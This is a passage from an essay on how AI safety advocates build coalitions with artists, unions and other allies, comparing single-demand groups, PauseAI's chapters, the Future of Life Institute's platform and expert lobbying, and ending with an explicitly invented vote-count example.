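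Some partners who doubt that AI threatens humanity might not only leave the coalition but also oppose its bills. Luccioni and LaCroix warn that licences for frontier models and thresholds of computing power can protect the biggest laboratories, because smaller developers and open-source projects may struggle to comply. This effect depends on how legislators write the rules. A partner who agrees with the warning could march with safety advocates and later testify against their bill. Phillips offers such a partner a reason to support it anyway, since a rule that makes companies contain their agents protects a bank or a hospital even if the agents could never threaten humanity.

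## How can advocates work with allies without adopting their cause?

A banker, an illustrator and a researcher who fears extinction can all support a rule that makes companies contain their AI agents, even if they agree on nothing else. Safety advocates have tried several ways to arrange such cooperation, which differ in how much the advocates have to say about their allies' other demands and what they can offer in return.

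### One demand and no other position

Some people thought "anti-AI" would be a simpler message than "anti-superintelligence", and urged Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to come out against AI art and robotic weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares declined in *Keep the Coalition Large*, on the book's website. They want a ban on superintelligence to attract people who disagree about AI art, drone warfare, self-driving cars and AI in schools. They encourage readers to work on those issues too, but ask them not to package any of the issues with superintelligence.

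The best argument for staying neutral on AI art is that it keeps the coalition larger, since taking a position would drive away either the people who make it or the people who hate it. Supporters of neutrality compare the situation to the Cold War, when East and West each considered the other a terrible threat, yet set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperated on nonproliferation treaties.

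This approach removes reasons for staying out, but it doesn't give people who doubt the danger a reason to join. Both governments in the comparison believed nuclear war was a danger, so each gained from cooperating. An illustrator who thinks superintelligence is a sales pitch gains nothing from a ban on it, and a group that takes no position on copyright can't offer her anything else.

Such coalitions may also not last. Leicht cites the Brexit campaign, which united people with very different motives behind one policy. Afterwards, UKIP, the party most associated with leaving the European Union, could not turn that support into votes on other issues. A ban on superintelligence would need defending for decades, long after the coalition that won it had dispersed.

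### Any motive, but a fixed demand

PauseAI US also has one demand, but it recruits people through their own grievances. Its members include artists angry about copyright, actors worried about digital replicas, climate activists, and people who fear human extinction from AI. The approach's main strength is that they do not have to agree on which harm matters most, because a pause on training stronger models would hold back the growth of all these harms. It has limited appeal for people whose complaint is about models already on sale, because a pause would leave those in place.

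A director of PauseAI Australia estimated, in the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other AI problems. The group therefore keeps its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. When someone raises data centres, its volunteers try to stick to facts and return to extinction. This is one person's estimate for one small chapter, but the group's approach is workable. It can admit people with other concerns and still lobby only on extinction, as long as those members continue to accept that focus.

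Another commenter relayed a warning that skilled political operators could take over the public anger such a movement gathers. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to restrain American railroads but which the railroads may have used against their competitors. AI companies could likewise set up a body to regulate themselves, get it a seat on the panel that approves research, and then block all research but their own.

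A second PauseAI Australia director replied with a story. A volunteer had proposed guidelines for ethical investors that would take a company's contribution to catastrophic risk into account. Within minutes, a representative of another national chapter, who had worked on climate, explained how companies could exploit the guidelines, citing examples of greenwashing. Recruits from other causes can therefore bring knowledge that the safety field lacks. But the representative recognised the trick from climate politics, whereas a member who joined over deepfakes might not notice a loophole in a rule on training runs.

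### Separate organisations

Leicht opposes a mass movement and would prefer many narrow organisations, each speaking for one constituency, such as artists on copyright or workers on labour issues. His model is Encode, a youth group that he thinks has made progress by focusing on laws against child sexual abuse material.

He expects such groups to resist takeover because their subject is fixed. If one embarrasses itself, the damage to safety organisations should be small, since the public does not think of it as a safety group. The narrow groups can still provide political weight when they and the safety organisations agree on a bill.

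However, a separate organisation has no duty to help. Laws against abuse images don't limit what a frontier developer may train, and Leicht himself warns that many AI policies would satisfy the public's wish for regulation without making anyone safer. An artists' group that wins licensing fees can stop campaigning. Safety donors could try to keep its support by funding it, but that would recreate the astroturfing he wants to avoid. His approach works best when the groups already want the same thing, as they did when the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws.

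### A broad, positive platform

The Future of Life Institute asks its partners to support a whole programme under the name "pro-human". By using a name that describes what they favour, the partners pre-empt the charge that they hate technology. According to Hardin, one supporter of the institute's declaration, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, spoke of "a bright future" if AI serves families and workers.

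The framing can win cooperation from the right. On 9 March 2026, five days after publishing the declaration, the institute announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. But the project focused on companion chatbots, while the institute's main concern is superintelligence.

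A platform with 33 principles bundles them together, so each one gives somebody a reason not to sign. Its most popular parts are also the vaguest. In the institute's poll, 83% agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI", a sentence that many AI executives would also accept. A legislator can learn little from that figure about how voters would react to a ban on a particular training run.

Critics also object to choosing messages by their popularity. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, despite deep disagreement with them, but raises concerns about organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. Asking voters what worries them is ordinary politics, and a group may sincerely hold a view that also polls well. The criticism would be fair if an organisation dropped its real concern because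 it polled badly, but the institute kept superintelligence in the declaration.

### Experts without a crowd

Many safety advocates still prefer to advise officials and companies rather than appeal to the public, which spares them from answering for what protesters say. Transformer credits this approach with the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. ControlAI lobbies in a similar way but talks openly about extinction. It has persuaded members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk without organising demonstrations.

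The gains have proved fragile because few voters would punish a politician for undoing them. Trump rescinded Biden's order. The EU was preparing to weaken and delay its Act when Transformer described these successes in November 2025, and a delay to some of the Act's main duties took effect in July 2026.

Leicht acknowledges a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and told Transformer that he had no solution to it. Yudkowsky and Soares treated mass persuasion as a distraction for decades but now pursue it. In February 2026 they met Bernie Sanders at their institute's offices in Berkeley. They still declined to take up other causes, so advocates who stop working only through experts need not adopt an ally's programme.

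### Names, money and rules

Whichever approach a group chooses, it can benefit from more radical groups only if the public can tell them apart. PauseAI and PauseAI US are legally separate and have different leaders, but a commenter on the PauseAI post thought that each group's actions would reflect on the other unless one of them changed its name.

Goldman (2026) describes an example of the problem in the Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when someone attacked Sam Altman's home. When she landed, she was asked about the suspect and explained that he had posted on a global server, not in her group's own channels. The distinction was accurate, but few readers are likely to remember it.

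The Future of Life Institute pays for a broad platform and is also the largest single funder of PauseAI, a single-issue protest group. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* disclosed that the institute also funds Transformer's publisher.

Public rules against violence offer some protection. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. Elmore told Goldman that she had expelled the two men who later founded Stop AI because they wanted to commit civil disobedience. Stop AI removed both of them in 2025. Stop AI said that Daniel Moreno-Gama, who is accused of attacking Altman's home, had once asked on its forum whether talk of violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting several months before the attack.

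The rule kept such talk off the forum, and Stop AI could cite it afterwards, but it could not control what he did elsewhere. It also does not satisfy Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced the field's funding. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence but thinks constant warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people. No code of conduct can answer that objection, because she objects to the warning itself. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, sees a clear difference between people who want to destroy technology and people who want to regulate or pause it. He told Goldman that ignoring the second group's concerns can feed resentment.

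### "We are anti-AGI"

A safety group can also name the technologies it supports. In November 2025, PauseAI supporters complained in the comments on Transformer's guide that it labelled them "anti-AI". One wrote that the group was "anti-AGI" (opposed to artificial general intelligence) and that this was completely different. Another quoted PauseAI's FAQ, which describes most members as techno-optimists and many as gadget lovers or AI developers. On 28 November, Transformer added a note that not all of the groups opposed all forms of AI.

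Despite the correction, another Transformer article called PauseAI an "anti-AI activist group" in April 2026, and a reader pointed out that the publication had already dealt with this. The same month, Fortune used "anti-AI groups" in a headline. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore herself puts PauseAI's kind of advocacy on the "anti-AI industry" side of a split she expects among effective altruists. Opposing an industry differs from opposing its technology, but headlines are too short to explain the difference.

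PauseAI's written exemption for narrow systems is much stronger evidence that it doesn't oppose technology in general than its members' fondness for gadgets, which nobody can check. A journalist can quote the exemption, and a legislator can copy it into a bill. A group with such an exemption would weaken this defence by supporting a boycott of AI art, because it would be opposing tools that its own proposal exempts.

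### Cutting ties

In 2026 PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. Readers commenting on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quoted its statement, which accepted criticism of harmful actions but condemned "attacks on people's character". A reader also quoted Elmore's view that working for an AI company is wrong and that the people who do it won't listen, however politely this is said.

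Some readers thought the break was overdue because she had alienated potential allies. Others found the principle too broad. A movement that warns about AI companies needs to be able to call an executive untrustworthy, which is a judgement of character. One reader warned that a growing movement would have to tolerate harsh critics. Another suggested that PauseAI should change its own name. Until one of the groups changes its name, newcomers will find two groups called PauseAI that no longer agree.

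Artists and unions had no part in this quarrel or in the expulsion of Stop AI's founders. Safety groups have mostly used these tools against others in their own movement.

### John Sherman and the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety did the same in 2025, when it parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, over his podcast remark about burning down AI laboratories. The Center had hired him to reach ordinary households. The hiring announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, praised his podcast, which had gained over 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months, and quoted him describing extinction as "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered".

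The Center was evidently willing to publish a graphic warning but not to employ someone who had talked about arson. When it let him go, it said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values.

In *quick takes* on a forum for effective altruists, dirk called the decision a surrender to a pressure campaign and thought it made the campaigners look right. One commenter replied that an organisation trying to pass laws sometimes has to compromise on its language to build alliances, and that people who want to talk like Sherman could do so elsewhere. Another worried about emotionally troubled listeners and, four days later, after the threat that led OpenAI to lock down its offices, felt that events had confirmed the worry. dirk objected that Sherman's words were far from incitement under American law, which requires a call for violence in the near future. That is a good defence against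 prosecution, but an employer can reasonably expect more than legality when choosing its national spokesperson.

After the parting, Sherman started an organisation in November 2025 to warn the public about extinction, and in 2026 he urged safety advocates to "run full speed ahead" towards parents and opponents of data centres. The Center later announced that Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Meta and the trading company Robinhood, would take over its public engagement work. She is unlikely to embarrass the Center in the same way, but her career could encourage critics who think the field is too close to the industry.

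Dismissing Sherman distanced the Center from anything he might say next, but it could not undo the hiring. The podcast had been running for 18 months when the Center chose him, and one commenter on dirk's post remarked that an organisation that would dismiss someone over such remarks could simply not hire him. Advocates can likewise read a potential partner's old speeches before forming an alliance, which is easier than breaking with the partner in public.

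### An invented vote

The choice of ally might affect a bill. Suppose a bill to require audits of frontier models needs 60 of 100 votes, and 48 members support it, 34 oppose it and 18 are undecided. Of the undecided members, 10 are friendly to labour and 8 to business.

The bill's backers have three options. They can support a boycott of AI art, which wins all 10 labour-friendly members and loses all 8 business-friendly ones. They can make no alliance and win half of each group. Or they can ask a union to endorse the bill and nothing else, which wins all the labour-friendly members and half of the business-friendly ones.

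| Choice | Existing supporters | Labour-friendly | Business-friendly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the boycott | 48 | 10 | 0 | 58 |
| No alliance | 48 | 5 | 4 | 57 |
| Union endorses the bill alone | 48 | 10 | 4 | 62 |

If exactly half of the undecided members vote yes, only the union's endorsement passes the bill. The boycott wins one more vote than making no alliance, but it may still be the worse choice. If each undecided member is instead equally likely to vote yes or no, the bill passes about 12% of the time without an alliance, because it needs at least 12 of the 18. With the boycott, it always gets 58 votes and fails. With the endorsement, it needs only 2 of the 8 business-friendly members and passes about 96% of the time.

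These results assume that all 48 existing supporters stay. If six of them dislike organised labour and withdraw when the campaign publicly allies with it, through either the boycott or the endorsement, the totals become 52 with the boycott, 56 with the endorsement and 57 with no alliance. Working alone then gets the most support but still falls short of 60. The endorsement still reaches 60 if it loses two existing supporters, but the bill fails if it loses three.

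Nobody has measured the real equivalents of these numbers, so advocates don't know how many undecided members would follow a union, how many supporters would leave because of one, or how firmly either group holds its view. They also can't be sure that a union would endorse a bill that gives its members nothing. SAG-AFTRA endorsed one such bill, California's SB 1047, but only after the legislature had passed it.

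If most undecided members are Republicans, a union's opinion may mean little to them. But some existing supporters may want the union's approval, and a sponsor who ignores the union to win over undecided members could lose those supporters' votes.
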